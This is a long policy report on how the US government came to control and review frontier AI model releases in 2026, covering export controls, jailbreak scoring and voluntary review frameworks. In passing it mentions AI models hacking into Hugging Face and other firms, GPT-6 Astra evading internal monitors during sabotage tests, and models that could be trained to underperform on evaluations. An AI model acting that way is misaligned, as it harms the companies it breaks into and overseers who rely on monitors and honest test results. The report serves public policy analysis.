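Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks runs from 0 ("informational") to 4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rater adds up scores on four criteria, but if the first score, for capability gain, is zero, the jailbreak is rated 0 without scoring the others. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack rates 4, and getting a model to reproduce a common tutorial example rates 0.

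The Amazon finding would score very differently depending on whose facts the rater accepts:

| Criterion | On Anthropic's account | On the government's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero, because weaker public models gave the same results | High or maximum, because users could reach Mythos's expert-level hacking |
| Breadth: how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on | Low, but above zero, because it worked on several flaws | High, if it strips away the guardrails in general |
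| Ease of weaponisation: how little effort separates the technique from a working attack | Low, because only one flaw came with exploit code | High, because Mythos can turn flaws into attacks by itself |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get the technique | Low or zero, because Amazon reported it privately | Medium or high, because Amazon found it within days and others reportedly found a workaround too |
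| Result | Level 0, after the first criterion | Probably level 3 or 4 |

The disagreement over capability gain matters most, because a score of zero there makes the other three scores irrelevant. Anthropic's case looks weakest on discoverability. Under the draft, techniques score low if they take months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps them confidential. Amazon kept the details private, but its researchers needed two days at most, and a hostile team might have been as quick.

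With a shared scale, both sides would have seen on 12 June that they disagreed about a fact they could test, though the scale would not have settled the question. Under the draft, a rater may also use judgement to raise the calculated level if it seems to understate the danger, but may never lower it.

Scores also depend on what other tools exist at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before then would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense for measuring what a single jailbreak adds, but as companies release stronger models, the same behaviour scores lower even if attackers as a group are becoming more dangerous. A government that shares Jassy's reported worry about the whole class of models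 might also want to measure the overall danger from attackers.

### How the models came back

Technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington over the weekend of 13 June. On Monday they met at the Commerce Department with researchers from CAISI and officials from Cairncross's office, and Lutnick joined by phone from the G7 summit in France. The company again argued that the concerns were overblown, and the talks ended with the controls in place. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials were demanding guardrails nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no developer can currently build such guardrails, so the two sides needed a lower standard to reach a deal.

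Lutnick partly relented on 26 June in a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes the recipients as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

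The list avoided the problem that had caused the general shutdown, because Anthropic now had to check only where users worked. That was practical for Mythos, which had few customers, all vetted, but would not have worked for Fable. Fable stayed offline, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A day later, the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve Fable's return.

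On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, ending the licence requirement. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over Mythos access for its other domestic and international partners.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three things that Anthropic had agreed to, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic set out its own commitments in more detail:

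- It will give government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse and notify officials, share the resulting safeguards for independent testing, and let officials see its threat reports before publication. It will also join the clearinghouse for software flaws that Order 14409 created.
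- It will set up teams for joint research and provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary security and evaluation standard.

Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing models before release for almost two years, including Fable. The dedicated teams, the computing power and the place in the clearinghouse go beyond that work. But the company did not say how long officials would have for early testing, or what would happen if they disliked a model that Anthropic still wanted to release. Those two points would matter most in another dispute like the one on 12 June.

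Anthropic had commercial reasons to settle. It was preparing to sell shares to the public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and Bove notes that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its products. The threat remained after the controls ended, because Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Kessler told Congress in July that other developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary path in the president's order.

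## From a request to OpenAI to an unpublished review process

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's two models were offline. It had been working with officials on the release since before the order of 12 June. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office then asked the company to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. The US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

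A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Lutnick had signed the order against Anthropic twelve days earlier, so OpenAI had reason to take the request seriously even though no law required it to comply.

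OpenAI's tests partly support the comparison with Mythos. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks, OpenAI reported that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview while writing about a third as much text. Against the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI also acknowledged that benchmarks cannot capture every way of combining a model with other tools.

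### Thirteen days of limited release

The preview began on 26 June, the day Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 to resume for a list of approved organisations. OpenAI had said only that it told the government which partners were participating, but several news outlets described a stronger government role. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved access customer by customer. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not named any of the roughly 20 approved customers.

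Altman announced the arrangement as "bad news", and OpenAI complained that it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. But the company did not object to government review itself, and said in the same statement that it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". OpenAI could plan around a regular review, but officials who picked customers one at a time could delay its sales indefinitely.

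The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. According to Quartz (2026), Altman said that Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross were involved in the approval and that reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), he speaks of "many changes" and calls the government's technical abilities "impressive". Without a list of those changes, outsiders can't tell how much safer the review made the model. Altman also had little to gain from criticising officials who would review his next model.

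On 7 July a source confirmed to Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and Axios reported this the next day. OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. A White House official rejected the term "green light", saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

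The official was right about Order 14409, which creates no licensing requirement. But OpenAI still held back a finished product it wanted to sell until officials were satisfied. A company may think it unwise to launch without officials' approval even when the law allows it. The closest thing to a test of launching without approval is Fable 5, which Anthropic released without a formal go-ahead and, by its account, without any objection from officials. The Commerce Department restricted it three days later.

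Altman also confirmed that he was still discussing a possible government equity stake with the administration. If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would have a financial interest in when OpenAI's competitors could launch their models.

### Who chooses the early users

A week after the general release, CNBC reported that the government had begun choosing which organisations got early access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CNBC's two sources, whose account is relayed in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), it did so through a programme called Gold Eagle. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak.

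Quartz (2026) interpreted the same CNBC report as describing a plan under which companies "would need" Washington's approval before bringing partners into a launch. The difference matters because a plan could still change or fail. The White House continued to call participation voluntary and denied that it approved releases.

Officials had influenced the choice of users before then. They had reportedly approved 111 organisations for Mythos, Lutnick's letter of 26 June came with a list, and OpenAI limited its preview to customers that officials had accepted. These cases make CNBC's account believable, but they do not establish a general rule. Lutnick's list was an exception to a legal order, and OpenAI accepted the restrictions on its preview as a temporary step towards a wider release.

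Gold Eagle is also an odd body to choose a company's customers, since Order 14409 created it as a clearinghouse for software flaws. Just Security notes that the order covers the clearinghouse and the review of frontier models in separate provisions, both voluntary. The explanation may be practical, because the critical infrastructure operators and software maintainers who join a clearinghouse to fix flaws are also strong candidates for early access to a model that finds them. Officials could use one membership list for both purposes without a written rule.

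### The clearinghouse in operation

The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the order's deadline for setting up a clearinghouse. It brings together the White House, CISA, the Treasury and the Pentagon with infrastructure operators and open-source software organisations that the administration did not name. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) explains that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and does not direct companies to fix anything.

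When Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would work with CISA's existing programmes. Data protection is the most pressing of these questions because a central list of unpatched flaws would be an obvious target for attackers.

In August, CISA and the Treasury introduced a Gold Eagle reporting tool. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes how the tool spots duplicate reports and helps confirm that a reported flaw is real. Both functions would save maintainers time.

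The experts Geller (2026) interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government had promised too much, though they expected some help deciding what to patch first. Their caution seems reasonable, because reducing duplicate reports does not make patches quicker to write, test or install.

### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework for reviewing new models had been ready by its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials presented the final version to company staff. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller companies among those attending.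 *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework.

Officials did not let attendees take the text home, scan it or photograph it, and Axios reports that companies have essentially been relying on memory since. Their lawyers cannot check the wording before a launch, and two companies may remember the same rule differently.

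What the public knows comes mostly from anonymous accounts by people whom officials briefed, which Axios and Nolan published that week:

| Subject | What people familiar with the framework reported | What they said was unclear, or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | What counts as state of the art or as a national security risk |
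| Timing | Up to 30 days of government access before release, on a model as close to launch as possible | How long a typical review will take |
| Reviewers | Officials from several parts of the administration, with no single agency in charge | Whom a company should contact and who will see its model |
| Security | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | Whether the limits apply to the developer's own staff |
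| Early users | Some "trusted partners" will get models before the public | Who they are and whether foreign governments can qualify |
| Open models | Outside the framework, which must not be read as restricting them once released | Whether a developer can still volunteer one for review |

The vague definition matters most to a company unsure whether its next model is covered. One source told Axios that the government's approach amounts to telling developers "you know what I mean". The classified test, which the order allows officials to share with developers, could set a precise threshold, but only for cyber capabilities. "National security risks" could also include help with biological weapons, so a developer that passes the cyber test might still not know whether officials expect to see its model.

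Officials have a good reason to ask for models that are almost ready. Safeguards often change late in development, so testing an early version may reveal little about what the public will get. But by then the company has set a launch date, and deeper changes to the model would be slow and costly. An early review would be better for finding dangerous abilities and a late one for checking safeguards, but the reported 30-day limit leaves little time for both.

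The limits on employees' access could matter more than the delay. Nolan takes them to mean that a developer's own staff could make only restricted use of the model during the review, though the phrase in Axios could also refer to government employees. Companies use unreleased models in their own work, so if Nolan is right, a review might slow a developer's research as well as its sales. It would also give the government some influence over internal use, which many earlier proposals for regulating AI overlooked.

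Recent events had shown why internal use matters. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Nolan reports that an unreleased model was involved. Anthropic then disclosed three break-ins by its models, and Meta disclosed one. Yet according to Axios' sources, the final framework includes no process for companies to report such incidents publicly. A review shortly before launch would also come too late to prevent an accident during earlier testing.

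### Why open models are exempt

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who confirmed the exemption for open models. One possible reason for the exemption is that these models were not yet as capable as the best American closed ones. Another is that the framework depends on developers' cooperation. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models, because their developers have no reason to submit them to Washington.

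That argument is convincing for Chinese developers but weaker for American ones, which could submit an open model before publishing it. Since nobody can recall published weights, a review before release would be more valuable for an open model than for the closed models the framework covers.

Developers of open models disagree about whether the exemption helps them. It spares them a possible month's delay, but some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed products that seem to have the government's approval. The exemption does not protect Chinese open models from other measures. Officials had earlier considered trade restrictions and a public warning against using those models.

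### The reasons for secrecy

Order 14409 classifies the cyber test but not the framework, and policymakers had expected to see the framework's details. The White House official who spoke to Axios on 3 August said only that the administration did not have to "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified. Semafor asked why the framework had not been published and got no reply. Officials had nevertheless told companies that they would hold a public event to promote it later that month.

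If the exact test tasks were public, a developer could train a model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worry American officials most. Neither risk applies to publishing the rules on how a company requests a review or how long officials may take. Keeping those rules secret may even make the framework less effective. Semafor reports industry concerns that companies left out of the briefing will not volunteer for a process they know little about. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's list of unresolved issues included which models it covers and the sharing of models with foreign governments. Critics in Congress and elsewhere want published rules or a civilian regulator.

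### Releases after GPT-5.6

On 21 July, Google became the next company to say publicly that it had given the government access to a model before releasing it. The model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, is for security work. Forlini's account does not give the length of that access or mention any changes that followed.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the company's Critical level. It said it would slow the model's development and expand testing. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official says that OpenAI "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay. Officials therefore knew about the model almost four weeks before its release, but the official did not say that the administration had asked for the delay.

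The tests that followed confirmed OpenAI's suspicion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model, working with expert assessors, found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. Sol had not produced a complete browser attack in the tests OpenAI described in June.

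OpenAI strengthened several safeguards before the release. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI applied stricter refusals to accounts that seemed risky, and a separate monitoring system could stop the model if it began an unauthorised action. The company limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to vetted defenders later. It also admitted in *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers told the model to attempt certain kinds of sabotage.

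OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme. Paying subscribers and developers would follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In its two September posts, OpenAI attributed the delay and the new safeguards to its own safety rules and did not mention a government review. The 27 days between the August announcement and the release were long enough for a review, but that alone is poor evidence that one took place.

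Officials had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which was below the company's Critical level, to about 20 customers. Surprisingly, OpenAI planned to give subscribers access to Astra, which was above that level, within days of launch. Officials may have trusted the safeguards more by September, or may have already examined the model in private. OpenAI had also restricted Astra's most dangerous functions itself, which left officials less to ask for. If CNBC was right about Gold Eagle, officials may also have approved the Daybreak organisations, but OpenAI presented the access rules as its own.

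It is unclear whether officials reviewed the main autumn releases, including Google's Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, or asked for changes to them. A review of Fable 5.2 seems likely, because Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security. But neither the companies that volunteer models nor the officials who test them have to announce a review. Without an announcement, customers waiting for a new model could not tell whether a government review had delayed it.

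### The request to pause cryptography research

In December the government turned its attention from models to what they had discovered. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. The agency also wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found.

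The companies responded on 5 December with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. Restricting access is a smaller concession than the NSA reportedly wanted, because researchers can keep looking for more weaknesses.

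This request concerned research, whereas the interventions over Fable and GPT-5.6 determined who could use a product. If the companies paused their research, customers would lose no existing service, but outside cryptographers might learn later, or not at all, that a method they rely on is weak. The August framework, as people familiar with it have described it, would be of little use here because it concerns models close to release, and a company can make a cryptographic discovery with an internal model it never intends to sell.

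The NSA has a legitimate reason to want caution, because replacing a widely used encryption method can take years, and publishing an attack before a replacement is ready would help criminals and foreign spies. But the agency also breaks other countries' codes, so it can benefit from a weakness that stays secret. A company that coordinates only with the NSA would be relying on it to put repairing everyone's systems ahead of its own intelligence work. A pause at two companies also would not stop researchers elsewhere from finding the same weaknesses.

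## The case for state control of the most capable models

Supporters of state control start from hacking, because that is where frontier models have already alarmed governments. Most officials and analysts make only part of the argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Some models give whoever holds them a decisive advantage in attacking and defending computer systems.
2. Few organisations can build such models, so a state with authority over those organisations can control who gets the advantage.
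3. If defenders get a model first, they can repair their systems before attackers have anything as good.
4. A company cannot weigh risks to a whole country, and it does not see classified intelligence about threats.
5. The state should therefore decide when companies release such models and to whom.

Governments give three more reasons: military work, AI that speeds up AI research, and the economy's dependence on a few providers. Some of these are reasons to call a model a strategic asset, and others to call it strategic infrastructure.

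### A scarce advantage in hacking

In Order 14409, Trump wrote that advanced AI capabilities "make our Nation stronger", and he made it national policy to protect American technology from theft by adversaries. The best public evidence that these capabilities give a decisive advantage is still that Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours.

The US government seems to want such a model for attack as well as defence. The Center for AI Safety cites a June *Financial Times* report that the NSA was using Mythos to conduct cyberattacks.

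Attackers benefit from restricting access to a model, because a flaw it finds is of little use to them once the target has patched it. But wide access helps with defense, since a country is safer when every hospital and bank can check its own software. These uses conflict when friends and enemies run the same programs. If an American hospital reports a flaw and the supplier fixes it, the NSA can no longer exploit that flaw abroad.

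A state can keep the advantage of the most capable models from rivals only while few organisations can build them. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated in the spring that China's AI industry was seven to eight months behind the American frontier. It also noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly had cyber capabilities similar to those of Mythos Preview. The capability's scarcity is disputed, but supporters of state control don't need it to last long, because a few months may be enough if defenders use them well.

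The case for involving the state is stronger when a second American company has the same capability, because one company's restraint achieves little if its competitor releases a similar model. In *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, Stan (2026) reports that Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, criticized companies that ask the government to stop them so that rivals do not get ahead. The problem is real even if such requests are self-serving. The US government can bind all the companies on its territory at once, but not those in China.

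Rivals could also steal the advantage. Rosen and Covino call model weights "strategic AI assets" and think most frontier companies could not keep out the most capable state hackers. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* points to Chinese breaches of Microsoft, the State Department and American telecommunications companies.

A rival with ordinary access to a model might not need to steal its weights. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* explains that China could try to copy Mythos through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A state therefore has reason to care who uses a hosted model even if the weights are secure.

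### Time for defenders

The leading developers accept much of the argument for early access. Sources told Axios that they wanted to work with the government to get defensive tools to defenders more quickly (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026).

A head start helps only if defenders finish their repairs in time, so Rosen and Covino think limited access works only if agencies share what they learn fast enough for others to patch.

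Anthropic had already given defenders early access through Project Glasswing, so the case for state control rests on what the state can add, which is partly the power to act on the results. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to fix a flaw, which no AI company can do. Officials may also know better than a software company which small utility supplies a military base. These are stronger reasons to treat the model as infrastructure and get it to many defenders quickly than to make the partners wait while the government has sole access for up to 30 days.

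### What a company cannot judge

A company that releases a model early keeps the revenue but bears only a small part of the harm if criminals use the model to attack a power company. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, argues that commercial incentives will therefore affect national security, including how well companies limit misuse. Even conscientious executives may give too little weight to harms that fall on others. Officials probably have the opposite bias, because people will blame them for an attack but seldom for delaying a useful product.

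Companies also lack information that governments may have. An intelligence agency might know that a hostile group is already trying to get around a model's safeguards, which could change the decision to release it. Rosen and Covino consider the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the natural hub for collecting such intelligence. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that in October Trump chose the office's director and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to head a new White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. The commission deals with competition and consumer protection, so the choice suggests that Trump sees AI as both a security matter and a market.

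Officials can share secrets with people who have clearance, which weakens the argument from secrecy. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work, and Rosen and Covino want intelligence officials to build channels to share threat information with industry. The government also has gaps in its own knowledge. According to their memo, CAISI has most of the government's technical expertise on frontier AI but lacks the legal authority and money for its task, and needs at least $84 million a year.

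Rosen and Covino accept most of the premises above but mainly recommend voluntary testing agreements, better security and shared intelligence. Supporting state control also requires believing that companies will sometimes refuse to cooperate when it matters most. Officials think Anthropic did so in June. Michael said the company refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours, though people close to Anthropic dispute the officials' account.

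### When a supplier can refuse

Military users have a more concrete worry about depending on a single supplier. Until late February, Claude was the only frontier model in use in classified settings, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. The Pentagon therefore could not immediately replace Anthropic when the two were in dispute.

Trump responded on 5 June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets the goal of a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". It tells agencies to make sure no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, although agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year.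 Breaking Defense notes that the waiver could allow agencies to use Mythos.

In this setting a model is both an asset and infrastructure, because the United States wants better models than its enemies have and wants them to work during a war. The waiver is good evidence that officials valued Mythos highly, since they made an exception for it while excluding its maker from other work.

But these military needs do not require control over public releases. The Pentagon can run copies of the models on its own computers, and it can write stricter contracts and buy from several suppliers, both of which the memorandum calls for. The memorandum's closest link to release policy is an instruction to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Officials could narrow that gap by delaying public releases, but the memorandum directs them to buy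 faster.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI can do a large share of AI research, a short lead might grow into a lasting one. In its 4 June essay *When AI builds itself*, summarised by the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic wrote that "the human role is narrowing" at each step of AI development and described a future in which AI systems fully automate their own development. Rosen and Covino think fully automated researchers may exist within several years.

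Governments worry that a leader in AI could widen its lead by using its models to speed up development. Rosen and Covino estimate that model performance doubles every four months, so an eight-month lead is two doublings, or a factor of four. Suppose the leader uses its models to cut its doubling time to two months while the follower's stays at four. Over a year, the leader's performance would double six times and the follower's three, widening the gap to five doublings, or a factor of 32. At its four-month pace, the follower would need 20 more months to match the leader's level at the end of that year.

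The result holds only if the leader alone speeds up. If both cut their doubling time to two months, the gap stays at two doublings, and the follower reaches the leader's current level in four months. If the follower steals the leader's weights, most of the gap disappears at once. The model and the research methods behind it are therefore strategic assets.

The argument applies mostly to models that developers use internally, and Rosen and Covino point out that existing testing agreements seem to cover only models meant for release. A public release can still help rivals' researchers, which is partly why Anthropic restricts Fable's help with developing frontier language models. Critics suspected that the company also wanted to hold back competitors. Anthropic first planned to hide these refusals from users but dropped the plan after complaints. A government might judge such limits more neutrally,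 provided it owned no stake in any of the companies.

How a government should use this power is less clear. A state that wants to stay ahead would encourage its companies to automate research as fast as possible, while one that fears losing control of AI would slow them down. The Center for AI Safety thinks a government willing to block models could also forbid full automation of research. Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a slowdown but said it would not pause alone.

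### Dependence on a few providers

Banks, hospitals and software companies could come to rely on a few AI providers much as they rely on electricity. *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, predicts that general-purpose models with cyber abilities will become a standard part of most organisations' computer systems. Ben Thompson, the business analyst who writes Stratechery, notes that Anthropic itself needs Amazon, Microsoft and Google to host its models, and all three have Pentagon contracts. A single government order against a developer or its hosts could therefore affect thousands of businesses.

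This is the clearest reason to call frontier models infrastructure, and it fits the plan in Order 14409 to widen access for hospitals, banks and utilities. This reason also justifies some state authority, since governments routinely supervise power companies. But that supervision mostly requires companies to keep serving customers, while the June order took two models away from customers who had done nothing wrong.

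### Nuclear materials, encryption and satellite navigation

In January, Amodei said that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson accepts the comparison and argues that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy it. Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, reasons from the state's monopoly on force. Americans may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun, he argues, because once private forces can defeat a government, it can no longer make laws or protect anyone.

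Both writers are talking about future AI, and Thompson says that current models do not rival the US military. Their argument is also partly a prediction. A state may well seize anything that threatens its power, but this doesn't show that it would be right to, or that it should act before the threat exists.

In 1946, the US Congress gave the federal government ownership of nuclear materials. This worked because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and can be counted. International inspectors can compare a country's records with what is in its stores. That check would not detect copied model weights, because the originals stay in place. A model that can write an attack can also debug a payroll program, whereas ordinary businesses have no use for weapons-grade plutonium. The government had also built the first bombs itself, so it did not have to take over a private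 industry with millions of customers. The chips and data centres needed to train frontier models would be much easier to count than the weights.

Michael prefers the example of encryption. Until the late 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon, and companies commonly sold foreigners a version with a 40-bit key, which has about a trillion possible values. Americans could get 128-bit keys, which would take about 300 septillion times as long to guess. This arrangement resembles Anthropic's division between Mythos and Fable.

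The US limits on exporting strong encryption are an awkward precedent for supporters, because the government had largely abandoned them by 2000. Foreign programmers could write strong encryption from published mathematics, and American companies were losing sales. The weaker encryption allowed for export also did lasting damage. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys. Frontier models differ from encryption in ways that help the supporters' case. Nobody can build one from published mathematics alone, and a provider can cut off a hosted model after selling access to it. A hacking model can also directly harm other people, whereas encryption mainly protects its user.

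Satellite navigation is the best example of something that is both an asset and infrastructure. The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its own use and then opened it to civilians, but it deliberately degraded the civilian signal so that positions could be off by about 100 metres. Users soon got round this by using receivers at known locations to measure the error and broadcast a correction. The US Coast Guard itself ran such a service for ships. President Clinton ended the deliberate degradation in May 2000.

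The government could make these choices because it owned the satellites, paid for them with taxes and had no competitor. Frontier models belong to companies that lose revenue whenever the state delays a release. Even so, GPS suggests that a state can keep a better version for its forces and still promise everyone else a reliable service. Europe and China nevertheless built their own systems, partly to avoid depending on the American military.

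### Whether a general-purpose tool can count as a weapon

Hundreds of millions of people use these models for homework, letters and code. A Noahpinion reader disagreed with Smith, arguing that AI is no more a weapon than the chips in a phone, which also work in missiles. The reader added that governments did not reclassify airliners as weapons after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that someone who learns from an AI how to make a virus still needs a laboratory.

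Smith replies that AI agents can now carry out tasks, not just explain them, so an agent might order the virus from a laboratory for an angry teenager. He grants that society tolerates dangerous machines when they are useful enough. Anyone can kill with a car, but banning cars would wreck the economy, and he thinks the same is true of AI agents. Supporters can also point out that export law has never been limited to weapons. The Congressional Research Service compares covered frontier models with the sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics on the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about forty countries to control goods with both civilian and military uses.

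The objection is strongest for biology, where a state can guard the physical step instead. AI chief executives, for example, have signed an open letter asking for checks on orders of synthetic DNA. A cyberattack needs only a computer and a target, so there is no similar step to guard. Hacking is therefore a better reason to restrict the model itself. But it supports restricting the hacking capability, as Anthropic already does by giving Mythos only to vetted users, not withdrawing a whole model that people also use for ordinary tasks such as writing letters.

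### Power over citizens

The other objection of principle is that a state that decides who gets the best models can favour its friends, leave its critics with weaker tools, and use the models on its own people. Amodei has pointed out that the government can already legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Thompson shares this worry. He thinks many protections people took for granted depended on surveillance being slow and laborious, which AI changes.

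The Center for American Progress considers the administration's influence over releases "unprecedented and dangerous", especially given what it calls Trump's history of retaliation. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that once access becomes a security question, decisions about it move out of open politics. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI whom Smith quotes, sees a threat to private property. He agrees that companies should not set policy for the military, but says the Pentagon should simply have cancelled Anthropic's contract.

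Supporters answer that somebody will hold this power anyway. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, asked whether "our elected leaders, or corporate executives" should regulate the military. Sam Altman reasoned similarly when OpenAI took a Pentagon contract, according to jasmi.news' *AI vs. the pentagon* (2026). Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, replies that people may judge a process by its results as well as by whether it is democratic. Voters can prefer elected government and still want a company to refuse a particular demand.

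Thompson proposes new laws and stronger oversight to address surveillance. The administration can cite its June memorandum, which says that national security agencies must not use AI to censor speech or carry out unlawful surveillance. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses such assurances as lip service. The memorandum's final section lends this criticism some support, since it states that the document creates no legally enforceable rights. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* adds that the memorandum does not settle who decides what counts as lawful.

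The appeal to democracy is the supporters' best reply, but it supports control by Congress at least as much as control by the president. Voters can't hold officials to account for a review process whose rules they have never seen. Thompson wants companies to submit to elected government, but he does not want the public to have less access. He thinks the best defence against AI is more AI, and that open models are therefore safer in the end.

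Smith fears that a few executives could command systems stronger than any army. If that happened, most people would probably prefer that an elected government hold the power. Today several companies sell comparable models, so a customer refused by one can try another. But if the government blocks a customer from all of them, only foreign or open models are left.

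## The case for published rules, or for none

American critics of the 2026 restrictions disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release. Some accept that it may have to, and want Congress to set the grounds, the time limits and the right of appeal. Others think any power to approve releases would slow the industry and invite political pressure, even under a carefully drafted law.

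### Critics who want a statute

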